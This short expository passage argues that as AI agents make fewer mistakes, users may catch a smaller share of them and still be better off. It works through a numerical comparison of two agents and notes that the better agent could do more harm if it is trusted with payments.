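As agents improve, users will get fewer reminders to check for mistakes and will be in a situation more like that of control room operators. They could then catch a smaller share of the mistakes and still be better off. Suppose one agent makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and its users catch 90% of them, missing 20. A better agent makes ten mistakes in the same number of tasks and its users catch only half, missing five. The better agent does more harm only if its missed mistakes are, on average, more than four times as damaging. That could happen if people let it make payments but trusted the first agent only to write drafts.
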